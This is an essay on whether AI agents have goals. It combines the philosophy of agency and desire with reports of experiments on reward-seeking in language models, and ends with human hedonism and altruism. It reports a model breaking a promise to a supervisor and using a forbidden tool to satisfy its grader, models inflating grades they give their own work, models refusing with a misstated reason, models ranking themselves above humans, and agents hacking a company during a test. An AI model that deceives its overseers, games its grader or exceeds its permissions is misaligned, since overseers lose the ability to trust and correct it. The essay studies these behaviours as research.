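The later paper *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) makes the stronger claim that systems can act for reasons if they search ahead with a model of their environment. The planner takes dice because its model contains a trader who swaps dice for stamps. Given the planner's goal, this fact counts in favour of taking the dice, and the planner represents the fact and acts on it.

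Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that this is only choosing by predicted value, and that acting for reasons, in the usual philosophical sense, takes more. On his account, a system qualifies if it can combine and revise its beliefs, reflect on its reasons, and endorse or reject them, though he leaves open whether there are simpler ways to qualify. The planner revises its predictions, but its program has no step for evaluating whether stamps are worth having. Both descriptions of the planner seem correct, and the disagreement is about how much the word "reason" should imply.

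Dung doesn't think that agency is all or nothing. He rates a system on five dimensions:

- *goal-directedness*, which in its minimal form means aiming at some state in many kinds of situation and restoring it after a disturbance,
- *autonomy*, or starting to act without a prompt and relying on what one has learned,
- *efficacy*, or affecting the world without somebody else's help,
- *planning*, which requires having learned what leads to what, and
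- *intentionality*, or acting for reasons.

The blue-shooting robot moves by itself and its laser has effects, but it would score badly on the other three dimensions. A chatbot that only produces text has no efficacy in Dung's sense, because a person has to act on the text. The stamp-buying agent has some, since it places the orders itself. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, also scores low on efficacy, as Dung accepts, but high on everything else. His scheme can't rank two systems by agency when each scores higher on a different dimension, but he doesn't think such systems can always be ranked.

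A system that scores fairly well may still lack desires. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds but sees nothing good in doing so. The lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describe how Butlin used this case in 2024. He accepted that some language-model agents are agents and represent their goals, but he thought that a desire must also play a part in practical reasoning and come from a process that tends to make an agent's desires cohere. People, for example, drop some desires after frustration and endorse others on reflection. In one simulated town, characters each run by a language model planned a Valentine's Day party together. However, their designers had fixed their goals, and the characters reflected on their memories without revising those goals.

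Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* (2025) takes the other side, arguing that a wide range of theories imply that such agents can have beliefs and desires. That is true of theories based on dispositions or prediction, but may not be true of theories that require a humanlike internal make-up. Pineda-Oliva, in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, rejects the radio case as an objection and holds that being motivated is enough for desire. *Desire homuncularism* is more sceptical than Butlin and compares the goals of the Go-playing program AlphaGo to a thermostat's, however complex AlphaGo's model of the game. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* adds some behavioural evidence, finding that models didn't improve their work to bring about outcomes they said they preferred.

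Butlin's requirement of coherence has a drawback. Soares's planner has a single goal, which it never revises and pursues through however many traders and detours are needed. If it lacks desires because its programmer wrote the goal in, then the word "desire" doesn't apply to the robot even though "it wants stamps" explains almost everything the robot does.

### Identical machines with different pasts

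If a goal depends on history, two identical machines can differ in their goals. Suppose a fault in a factory fills a blank robot's memory with random numbers, and by an absurd coincidence they match the trained robot's parameters exactly. The new robot fills albums just as well and would behave identically in every test. On Butlin's account it has no goals. (Philosophers usually discuss a replica of a person that forms by chance in a swamp, and Butlin accepts that it wouldn't immediately be an agent.)

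In a more realistic case, engineers record what the trained robot does in each situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to mimic it. Butlin denies that the mimic is an agent. The original robot walks to the shop door because going there is useful, but the mimic does so because this was the correct answer in its training data. He defends this appeal to history by pointing out that neither AlexNet nor a network that learned to play video games by reward reasons much when it responds. An account that considered only that moment would have trouble telling the two networks apart, although they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

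This supports using history to explain where a behaviour came from. It is less convincing as a reason to deny that the mimic has a goal, because we can predict what the mimic will do next in the same way we would for the original. Other accounts of agency leave history out. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the results of different actions as the essential property. By that standard, Hay's device is an excellent example of an agent, and a robot with a bare policy may not be one.

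*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for a 2026 conference, argues that present use and human intentions, rather than training history, should decide what the internal states of AI systems represent. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, even if it was trained to predict words. The chatbot's parts get their functions from what they contribute to answering, whether or not the engineers understand them. Similarly, microscopic mineral plates made Roman concrete durable in seawater, which served the builders' purpose even though they knew nothing of the plates. The paper argues that researchers who study a network's insides mostly want to know how it does its current job, so its past is less relevant to them.

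That seems reasonable for deciding when a part has failed, but it would work badly as a theory of what a robot wants, though the paper doesn't offer it as one. If a bottle-cap dealer bought the trained robot and put it to work in the warehouse, the robot's function would change immediately, but it would keep reaching for stamps.

### Stamps or reward

Even if an agent's history gives it a goal, more than one description of that goal may fit the history. Toads enter a visual state when they see something small, dark and moving, and in the past, toads that had this state caught more flies. The philosopher Karen Neander says that the state represents small, dark, moving things. The 2026 conference paper uses a similar example about frogs and says that the state represents flies. Both descriptions fit the evolutionary record.

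The trained robot's history is similarly open to more than one interpretation. One can argue that the parameters behind its arm movements are for getting reward, because training kept the parameters that led to reward. If the detector in the training equipment had also registered bottle caps, training would have strengthened reaching for them too. This agrees with Butlin's view that a reinforcement learner's goal is greater reward.

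But the same argument would give every organ the function of producing descendants. Biologists say that the heart is for pumping blood, and Neander likewise defines a part's function as what earlier parts of its kind did to *contribute* to reproductive success. By analogy, the robot's parameters are for putting stamps in the album, and reward was the result of doing so.

More varied training can rule out some candidate goals, such as "go right" in CoinRun. But it can't distinguish wanting stamps from wanting reward, since every rewarded choice of a stamp fits both. So two robots with identical training records could choose differently the first time someone offers them points instead of a stamp.

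## What experiments show about the goals of present AI systems

Offering a stamp-collecting robot a choice between a stamp and points is a simple test of its goal, because it can't have both. Language models are harder to test this way. Suppose a model writes a program, and a grader scores the program by running some checks. A model whose goal is a working program and a model whose goal is the grader's approval will both write a program that works, as long as the grader rewards what the user wanted. More training of the same kind won't separate them, since both already get full reward.

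An obvious shortcut is to tell the model that its grader wants something different from the user. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They asked one model for an odd number and put a stray block of data next to the request, describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model ignored the request in order to satisfy the grader. But other models took such hints for a test. One decided that the grader's stated preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead. Another sided with the user on the grounds that graders would reward this, so a reward-seeking motive produced an answer that looked loyal to the user. (The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how common each reaction is.)

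Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough to identify its goals either. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. So in some transcripts they acted on what they knew about the grader without writing about it.

Investigators of real incidents may have little evidence of an agent's goals beyond its messages and reasoning. After OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, the nonprofit METR inferred from this evidence that the agents were trying to learn how to exploit the automated scoring, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). METR had to use similar models to search the records, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, admits in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue,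 watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that this analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues therefore kept the prompt the same and changed what the model believed about its grader. They used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, set in a fictional world where the grader has a certain preference. Then they trained the model under study to predict the text of these documents, as it had earlier been trained to predict ordinary text. "Belief" here means whatever the model learns from the documents and uses later.

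Most of the preferences concerned trivial coding style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks in Python, which makes no difference to how the program runs. The documents describe what somebody rewards or prefers but never show an AI system acting on those rewards or preferences, because the model might then simply copy that behaviour.

A model's response to a single implanted belief turned out to be hard to interpret. If a model learns that graders reward double quotes and starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users probably like double quotes too. In early trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required a certain style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style to please them.

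The solution was to make two parties disagree. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants double quotes and OpenAI's leadership wants single quotes, and another copy learns the reverse. Let R be the share of a copy's programs that use double quotes. The measure is then

grader gap = R(grader wants double, leadership single) − R(grader wants single, leadership double)

If the copies use double quotes in 90% and 20% of their programs, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the leadership has a negative gap. The gap is zero for a model that always uses double quotes, whatever it believes, and for one that fails to recall the documents while programming.

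Changes in percentage points can mislead when a habit is already strong, since a model that uses double quotes 98% of the time can hardly use them more. To compare changes across tasks, the researchers therefore convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and then subtract. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% is a change of about 0.70, while going from 50% to 60% is a change of about 0.41.

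The researchers checked the measure on models whose loyalties they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the measure identified the right party every time. The grader-pleasing version, for example, had a gap of 81 points when the documents set the grader against users. But on three other kinds of task, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, which started from a model that already favoured the grader and didn't make it very loyal to users. This is plausible, since the version leaned less towards the grader than the original did. But it means that we can't infer much from a small gap in a model whose loyalties nobody knows.

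### Broken promises

The main experiment used four checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its training. They came from a run that trained o3 for capability by reinforcement learning, without safety training. The researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three matters of style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. On average over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to anything in the documents. The increase was clear in some tests, but the evidence was mixed in others.

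The choice of quotation marks has little practical importance, so the researchers also tested honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its programming task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Another copy had learned the reverse. The table shows the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise.

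| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap in log-odds is about 0.7 early in training and 4.2 late in training. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. But it also worked out that the grader's checks would fail if it kept its word, so it made the promise and then used the tool anyway.

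The 87% is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke its promise before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty had a much larger effect, cutting the rate to 9%. One would expect this if the late checkpoint had assumed from the start that graders reward finished tasks. (Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, probably because they discuss honesty so much.) The same pattern appeared in a second test, which pressures the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

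Reinforcement learning needn't produce this sensitivity to the same degree in every model. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had separately trained two models on programming tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version on whether it built lists in the style the grader preferred. The average gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that Kimi learned to seek reward more slowly. The documents also concerned OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may influence another company's model less.

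The documents didn't mention test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something more general than a few tricks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, points out that a model could instead learn to skip difficult tests as a narrow habit, without ever reasoning about reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker can behave well if it expects the grader to reward good behavior.

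### What kind of reward-seeking this is

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which had no way of learning about its reward, the late o3 checkpoint had information about its grader and acted differently because of it. This is reward-seeking in the wide sense, and fairly strong evidence against the view that reward only shapes a language model's habits and the model never takes reward into account.

This result doesn't establish that the model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval as an end and one that seeks approval to protect something else, for instance to keep training from changing its goals. Either model would break the promise when it believed that the grader rewarded doing so. One might be able to tell them apart by also making the model believe that nobody will use the score to train it or to decide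 what happens to it. A model that sought approval only for protection would then have no reason to care about the score. But it would be hard to make a model believe this without affecting its other beliefs, and a model might also keep pleasing graders out of habit.

The result doesn't meet Turner's test either. That test requires a model that usually prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting more reward, and that tries to influence the reward signal itself. In the promise experiment, breaking the promise both finishes the task and earns the reward, so the model never has to choose between them. In tests of reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints searched for or opened a grading script in up to a third of the runs. Reading the script doesn't change it, though it would be a useful first step toward changing it.

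The checkpoints aren't publicly available products, and they didn't go through the safety training that OpenAI would normally add. Nearly all the tasks were short, and the increase over time comes from one training run of one model family. The researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked, and even then some models recalled little of what they had learned while doing the tasks. A more capable model might notice that someone had tampered with its beliefs and hide its preferences. The measure compares only the parties named in the documents, so another influence, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, may have mattered more than any of them.

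Fine-tuning on 20 million tokens (roughly pieces of words) might itself change a model in ways unrelated to the belief. The researchers didn't compare the original and fine-tuned models broadly enough to rule this out. Such changes seem unlikely to explain the main result, because both copies of a checkpoint were fine-tuned on the same kind of documents, and the gap between their behaviour was far larger late in training than early on.

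### Models that mark their own work

In these experiments, the model never graded its own work. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied what happens when a model's grade for its own work is the reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In the first condition, an external measure of accuracy determined the reward. In the second, the model also graded its answer from 0 to 1, but the external measure still determined the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward.

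In the third condition, the model's best strategy is to give itself 1 every round. Suppose each round's reward counts γ times as much as the previous round's, with γ below 1. A model that always gives itself 1 earns a total of 1/(1 − γ). If honest work earns r on average, a model that does one honest round and then switches to giving itself 1 earns r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is 1 − r, whatever γ is. With r at 0.2, the model therefore earns 0.8 less on average in each honest round than it would by giving itself 1.

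The training moved the models in this direction. On summaries, which are hard to grade, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 when its own grades determined the reward, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With external rewards, both were about 0.20. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so the model greatly overrated its work even without an incentive. Inflation was smaller on the film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades while still answering three-quarters of the arithmetic questions correctly, so a model can learn to do both.

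Africa and Ting call this wireheading, but it isn't good evidence that either model wanted reward. They trained the models with REINFORCE, so a model could learn to give high grades in the same way the robot learned to open the left drawer, without learning that the grade and the reward were connected. The models also didn't have to find a way into the scoring system, because the experimenters had given them control of it.

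The experiment shows that disconnecting the grade from the reward removes much of the inflation. Africa and Ting caution that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation better. Such a model might give itself high grades to influence whether people trust or deploy it, even if the grades had no effect on its training. Nothing in the reward function would then explain the inflated grades.

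### Coherent choices

Researchers can also ask a model what it prefers, without considering its rewards. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Each question presented two outcomes, and the model had to answer A or B to show which it preferred. The researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

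They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, they treated the utility of each outcome as varying around an average μ with a variance σ². The chance that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns the distance into a probability, using the bell curve. If the parrot's average is 1 point above a goldfish's and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should pick the parrot about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that the researchers didn't use to fit it, the more the model's answers resemble those of an agent with a single ranking of outcomes.

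Larger models gave more decisive answers and contradicted themselves less. A model contradicts itself if, for example, it prefers a parrot to a goldfish, a goldfish to a hamster, and a hamster to a parrot. Choosing at random would produce circular preferences like these in a quarter of all sets of three options. The largest models had them in fewer than 1% of sets.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Probably no developer wanted some of the rankings, including those in which models valued themselves above humans. The researchers reject the idea that the models merely repeat opinions from their training data, because they wouldn't expect haphazard repetition to produce such an orderly ranking.

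The order in the model's answers needs explaining, but a consistent ranking isn't necessarily a goal. A historian could rank 500 medieval kings by how much they enjoyed hunting without contradicting himself. Soares's robot uses its utility function to choose what to do, while the function that Mazeika and colleagues calculated only summarises a model's answers to questions. Choosing an option in these questions doesn't bring it about. Testing whether the ranking also guides the model's behaviour requires giving the model something to do.

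### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven language models. They first repeated the choice experiment with animals, countries, religions and political policies. The fitted rankings predicted new choices about 94% of the time on average, so these models also had coherent preferences.

Next, they asked each model to enter a competition with an essay, a grant proposal abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. For each task, the model wrote one version for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not told about the outcomes, then judged which text was better.

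The models did not write better texts for the outcomes they preferred, though they should have if they cared about those outcomes the way Soares's robot cares about stamps. Across 8,400 pairs, the judges chose the text written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, ignoring ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. No model showed a reliable effect on any of the four tasks.

This result could mean that the models always write as well as they can, or that the judges can't tell good texts from bad ones. So Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt.

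| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges chose the first text |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model prefers, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", or "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

Urging the models to try hard reliably improved their writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. It made essays about 17 words longer on average and deepened their arguments, while promising the models an outcome they preferred changed the length by less than a word. The improvement shows that the models were able to write better and that the judges could detect it.

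The models wrote no better when lives were at stake than when nothing was, even if the outcome was saving 1,000 people. Unattractive outcomes probably don't explain this, since even the bottom-ranked outcomes involved saving lives in three of the four subject areas. A conscientious writer would try hard for those too, which could hide a difference between high- and low-ranked outcomes, but would also make the texts better than those written with nothing at stake. The effect also didn't grow as the difference in utility increased, and letting the models reason before they wrote an essay made no difference.

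The models may also never have believed in the sponsor. Ackerman doubts this, because harmful outcomes presented in the same kind of prompt did change their writing. That reply is reasonable but incomplete. A model may have learned to do badly, or to refuse, whenever a request mentions a weapon, even if it doesn't believe the story. Similarly, a person who thinks a competition is fake might still not want to write for it if the prize was a bioweapon.

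Zhou and Ackerman conclude that choice experiments don't detect "desires" that motivate models the way similar preferences would motivate an animal. This seems right for the outcomes and tasks they tested. They didn't test the most advanced models because of cost, and they acknowledge that other preferences or settings might have given a different result.

### Advice, refusals and hard work

Models' preferences predict some of their behavior. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's tests of five leading models, which it doesn't name, on 72 possible recipients of donations. Each model ranked the recipients in much the same order whether it compared them in pairs or sorted them all at once. When the researchers asked in separate conversations where a user should donate, all five models gave advice that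 followed their own rankings almost exactly. The models also more often refused to give advice when the question involved recipients they ranked low.

A model's advice is quite a weak test of its motivation, however. "Which of these do you prefer?" and "Which of these should I give to?" are nearly the same question, and a model could answer both from the same associations without wanting anyone to receive money. The researchers think their results probably reflect associations learned from training data, not the pursuit of goals.

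The models' effort tracked their preferences much less consistently. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, supposedly to help a user win money for one of the recipients. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. The differences were small. In one of the first two models, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks that involved searching the web or solving security puzzles, the researchers found no effect in any model, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

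Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh weaker preferences when a user needs help. Models may also already be doing nearly as well as they can on tasks of this kind. Before settling on writing, Ackerman and Zhou tried telling models to do their best on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, and this didn't raise their scores. If telling a model to do its best can't improve its performance on a task, a donation to its favourite cause probably can't either, however much the model cares about it. The writing experiment is therefore the more informative of the two, because it used tasks where the models had room to improve.

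The refusals also show why a model's stated reasons need checking. When asked to answer questions on behalf of a recipient it ranked low, a model sometimes said it was declining because this would be cheating, but the pattern of its refusals suggested that it declined because of who the recipient was.

### Models that report their own motivation

Results that seem to point the other way come from Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o, how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks, on a scale up to 100. The models gave programming tasks high scores and repetitive ones, such as counting from one to a billion, low scores. When the researchers asked again, the answers were similar. In separate conversations, where the model had to choose one of two tasks to carry out, it tended to choose the one it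 had rated higher. (The researchers stopped it before it started, so the choice cost it nothing.)

Reported motivation also correlated with the quality of the work, as rated by another language model. The correlation was about 0.33 to 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nahum and colleagues point out that studies of people find correlations of a similar size. They conclude that language models behave as if they have motivation, but they don't claim that it exists as an internal state.

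When a reader cited this study as apparent counter-evidence, Ackerman replied that the two experiments measure different things. He and Zhou kept the task the same and varied only what would happen if the model did well. Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks, and a model that says it is keen on a task may be predicting that it will do it well. Higher keenness scores would then go with better work even if the model had no preference about which task it did. Ackerman also stressed that his study concerned preferences from choice experiments, because people have used these to argue that models have humanlike values.

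His point about prediction fits some of the details. A factor analysis of the models' answers separated wanting to do a task, which combined interest, challenge and value, from being able to do it. But the two were strongly correlated, and both were associated with higher overall motivation. When the models explained their low scores, some called the task tedious, while others said they weren't capable of it. The reports also resembled human motivation where this makes little sense. For example, the models said they were highly motivated to volunteer at an animal shelter.

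Nahum and colleagues also put short messages in front of the same task. Telling a model that the task was futile or meaningless reliably reduced its effort and the quality of its work. Offering it $1,000 made it report more motivation, but had mixed effects on what it produced. For four of the five models, threatening a loss of money worked better than offering a gain.

The message about futility contained the words "no point in trying hard", which are close to an instruction not to try, and Zhou and Ackerman's appeal for effort was also an instruction. A model that did whatever its prompt seemed to call for would respond to both, but would have no reason to write better to help pandas. Most of the findings about effort are therefore compatible with a model that wants to follow instructions, and also with one that has learned to follow them without wanting anything. The response to the threat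 of losing money is harder to explain this way, because the threat contained no instruction about how hard to work. The same is true of the response to harmful outcomes in the writing competition, where nobody had asked for worse texts. But Zhou and Ackerman had chosen those outcomes because developers had probably trained the models to avoid them, whereas it is unlikely that anyone had trained a model to write better essays to help pandas.

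## Whether people want anything other than pleasure

Unlike the language models in the writing competition, people usually do work harder for outcomes they prefer. But some philosophers suspect that people never want the outcome itself. The second half of Soares's *The Stamp Collector* (2015) is about this suspicion. The philosophers who misunderstood the robot meet some humans, and for the first few weeks, everything the humans do seems to bring them pleasure. They eat good food, have sex, and sometimes earn money to spend on pleasures later. Then one gives a lot of money to charity. After a few minutes' thought, the philosophers decide that the pleasure of giving must have outweighed the pleasure of spending. Next, a mother jumps in front of a car to save her child. The philosophers are stunned, until one starts to explain her choice by the immediate micro-pleasure of deciding to jump,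 and Soares cuts him off mid-sentence.

The philosophers are defending *psychological hedonism*, the thesis that people want only pleasure and the absence of pain for their own sake, and want everything else as a means to these. *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (Stich, 2006) treats it as one version of *psychological egoism*, the thesis that all our intrinsic desires are self-interested. Other egoists allow intrinsic desires for wealth, power or survival. Hedonism is a claim about every desire, so one counterexample would refute it, even one as ordinary as a collector wanting a complete set of stamps for its own sake.

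People often defend the thesis that we ultimately want only pleasure by saying that everyone does what they want to do. That is nearly true by definition and leaves open what they want. A related defence is that people feel pleased when they get what they wanted. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, call this the weak form of hedonism and point out that it is compatible with altruism, because pleasure can be a consequence of reaching a goal without being the goal. Only the strong form, in which pleasure is always the goal, conflicts with wanting something else for its own sake.

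The strong form can explain the mother without any micro-pleasures. Suppose her future is worth 40 units of pleasure if her child lives and −20 if she has to grieve, and death is worth 0. If jumping is sure to save the child and gives her an even chance of surviving, it is worth 20 to her on average, while standing still is worth −20, so a perfectly selfish mother would jump. Bernard Mandeville, an eighteenth-century writer whom Batson and Shaw quote, thought there was no merit in saving a baby about to drop into a fire, because self-preservation compels us to prevent the pain we would feel watching it fall.

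This version also makes a prediction that could turn out false. Imagine a pill that would make the mother forget she ever had a child and leave her as happy as before. Standing still and taking the pill is worth 40, so it predicts that she will let the car come. If she jumps anyway, she wanted more than her own future pleasure. A hedonist can still reply that the thought of taking the pill is horrible. But that moment of horror would have to outweigh the whole difference in pleasure between the two futures, which makes it the same kind of explanation as the micro-pleasure in Soares's story.

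One of Soares's readers described a milder, real-life case. After giving up Christianity, the reader was confused to still want to donate to charity. The reader felt fairly sure that donating half as much and spending the rest on visiting friends in Guatemala would bring more happiness, but didn't want to. This is weak evidence, since people can be mistaken about their own goals. Another reader objected that people give more when somebody is watching.

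### Butler's stone

In his *Fifteen Sermons* of 1726, the English clergyman Joseph Butler argued against hedonists that pleasure comes from getting something we already wanted. We enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. The appetite must come first, and it must be for food, not for the pleasure of eating it. In the same way, a stamp thrills a collector but not other people, and the obvious explanation is that the collector wanted it.

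Many philosophers long thought this had settled the matter. In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson object that it shows at most that a desire for food comes before the pleasure of eating, not where that desire came from. Someone might want food because they want pleasure and believe that eating brings it. The desire for food would then precede the pleasure, as Butler says, and still be a means to it.

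Butler could ask how the person came to believe that eating is pleasant, since they must have enjoyed their first meal before they had any such belief. But some pleasures don't seem to need a prior desire. People enjoy smells they have never smelled before, and a baby can enjoy its first taste of sugar without having wanted sugar. A hedonist can therefore say that we are built to enjoy certain things, find out which they are, and then pursue them for the enjoyment. Butler's argument works better for pleasures that are hard to explain without a prior desire. If a woman is delighted to hear that a stranger's lost dog has come home, we naturally suppose that she cared about the dog or its owner, though she might simply be built to enjoy good news.

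### The experience machine

Robert Nozick proposed a more direct test in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You would choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you wouldn't know they weren't real. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in. He concluded that we want to do certain things, not only experience doing them, and that we want to be in contact with reality.

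His argument resembles the experimenter's offer to raise the robot's stamp counter, since the machine gives people the experience of something without the thing itself. Most philosophers have used it for a slightly different purpose, to argue against "mental statism". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes this as the view that only our mental states make our lives go better or worse. Mental statism is about well-being, and someone could believe that the machine would be best for them and still not want it, or want it without believing that it would be best. Psychological hedonism depends only on what people would choose, and why.

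Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse because they don't want to abandon the life they know, so in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (de Brigard, 2010) he reversed the choice. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been connected to such a machine by mistake and that their whole life so far was a simulation. They could return to their real life, or stay connected and have their memory of learning this removed. A third were told nothing about their real life, a third that they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

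Only 13% of the prisoners wanted to go back, compared with about half of the students in each of the other two groups. De Brigard told another group only that their real life was not at all like the one they knew, and 59% chose to stay in the machine. If contact with reality were as important to people as Nozick thought, more of them should have left. De Brigard concludes that *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer things as they are, can explain Nozick's result too. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), he adds that people may be avoiding a risk.

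It doesn't follow that people want only pleasure. Life as a multimillionaire in Monaco is probably more pleasant than most undergraduates' lives, yet half of those offered it turned it down. Someone who keeps a familiar life instead of a happier one isn't choosing by pleasure, unless they doubt that they would enjoy the change. De Brigard's study weakens the claim that people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality. The refusals are still a problem for hedonists, although the answers of participants told they were really prisoners show that people care a great deal about how their lives will feel.

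The students may also have been thinking about other people. According to McConnell Center's *A response to experience machine* (2022), the reversed version removes a common worry about Nozick's, that plugging in means abandoning people who depend on you. But leaving the machine means losing the friends you have in it. *Experience machine experiments* reports that Basil Smith argued in 2012 that a preference for keeping existing relationships might explain De Brigard's result and might be quite rational. If those friends are part of the simulation, this attachment is odd. The students may have wanted the experience of their friends' company, which would be consistent with hedonism, or they may not have understood that the friends weren't real.

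In a 2014 study, Dan Weijers tried to remove attachment to the status quo altogether. He asked people about a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. The stranger now has to settle in one or the other. Asked to ignore the effects on everyone else, 55% thought the machine would be best for him. People are therefore much more evenly divided than Nozick supposed. However, the study asked what was best for the stranger, and people may want things for themselves that they don't think are good for them.

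All these studies record what people say about a hypothetical machine, so they can't show what anyone would do if really offered one.

### Helping Elaine

Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, studied people who faced a real decision, or believed they did. He used the same test to tell means from ends as in the case of the robot and the trader. Batson and Shaw illustrate it with Suzie, who suddenly becomes attentive to her well-off colleague Frank. When her father sends her two concert tickets, she walks past Frank to invite John.

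Batson first set out to test the hedonist explanation that people help someone who is suffering in order to stop the unpleasant feeling of seeing it. If so, they should be just as willing to walk away when that is easier. In an experiment that Batson and four colleagues published in 1981, 44 women students watched what they believed was closed-circuit television of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. Elaine was an actress on videotape. She reacted badly to the shocks and explained that as a child she had been thrown from a horse onto an electric fence. The experimenter then asked the student watching whether she would take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place.

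Some students knew they had to watch only the first two of ten rounds, so they could leave if they refused to help. The others would have to keep watching. The researchers also gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with answers either much like the student's own or very different, because people tend to feel more empathy for someone like themselves. The table shows how many students offered to take Elaine's place.

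| | Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving was easy | 18% | 91% |
| Leaving was difficult | 64% | 82% |

Students with little empathy behaved as a hedonist would expect. Most helped if they would otherwise have had to watch, but few helped if they could leave. Students with more empathy helped even when they could leave. Each group had only eleven students, so the difference between 91% and 82% is one student, while the difference between 18% and 91% is eight. Batson and Shaw report that more than half a dozen experiments of this kind have had the same pattern of results.

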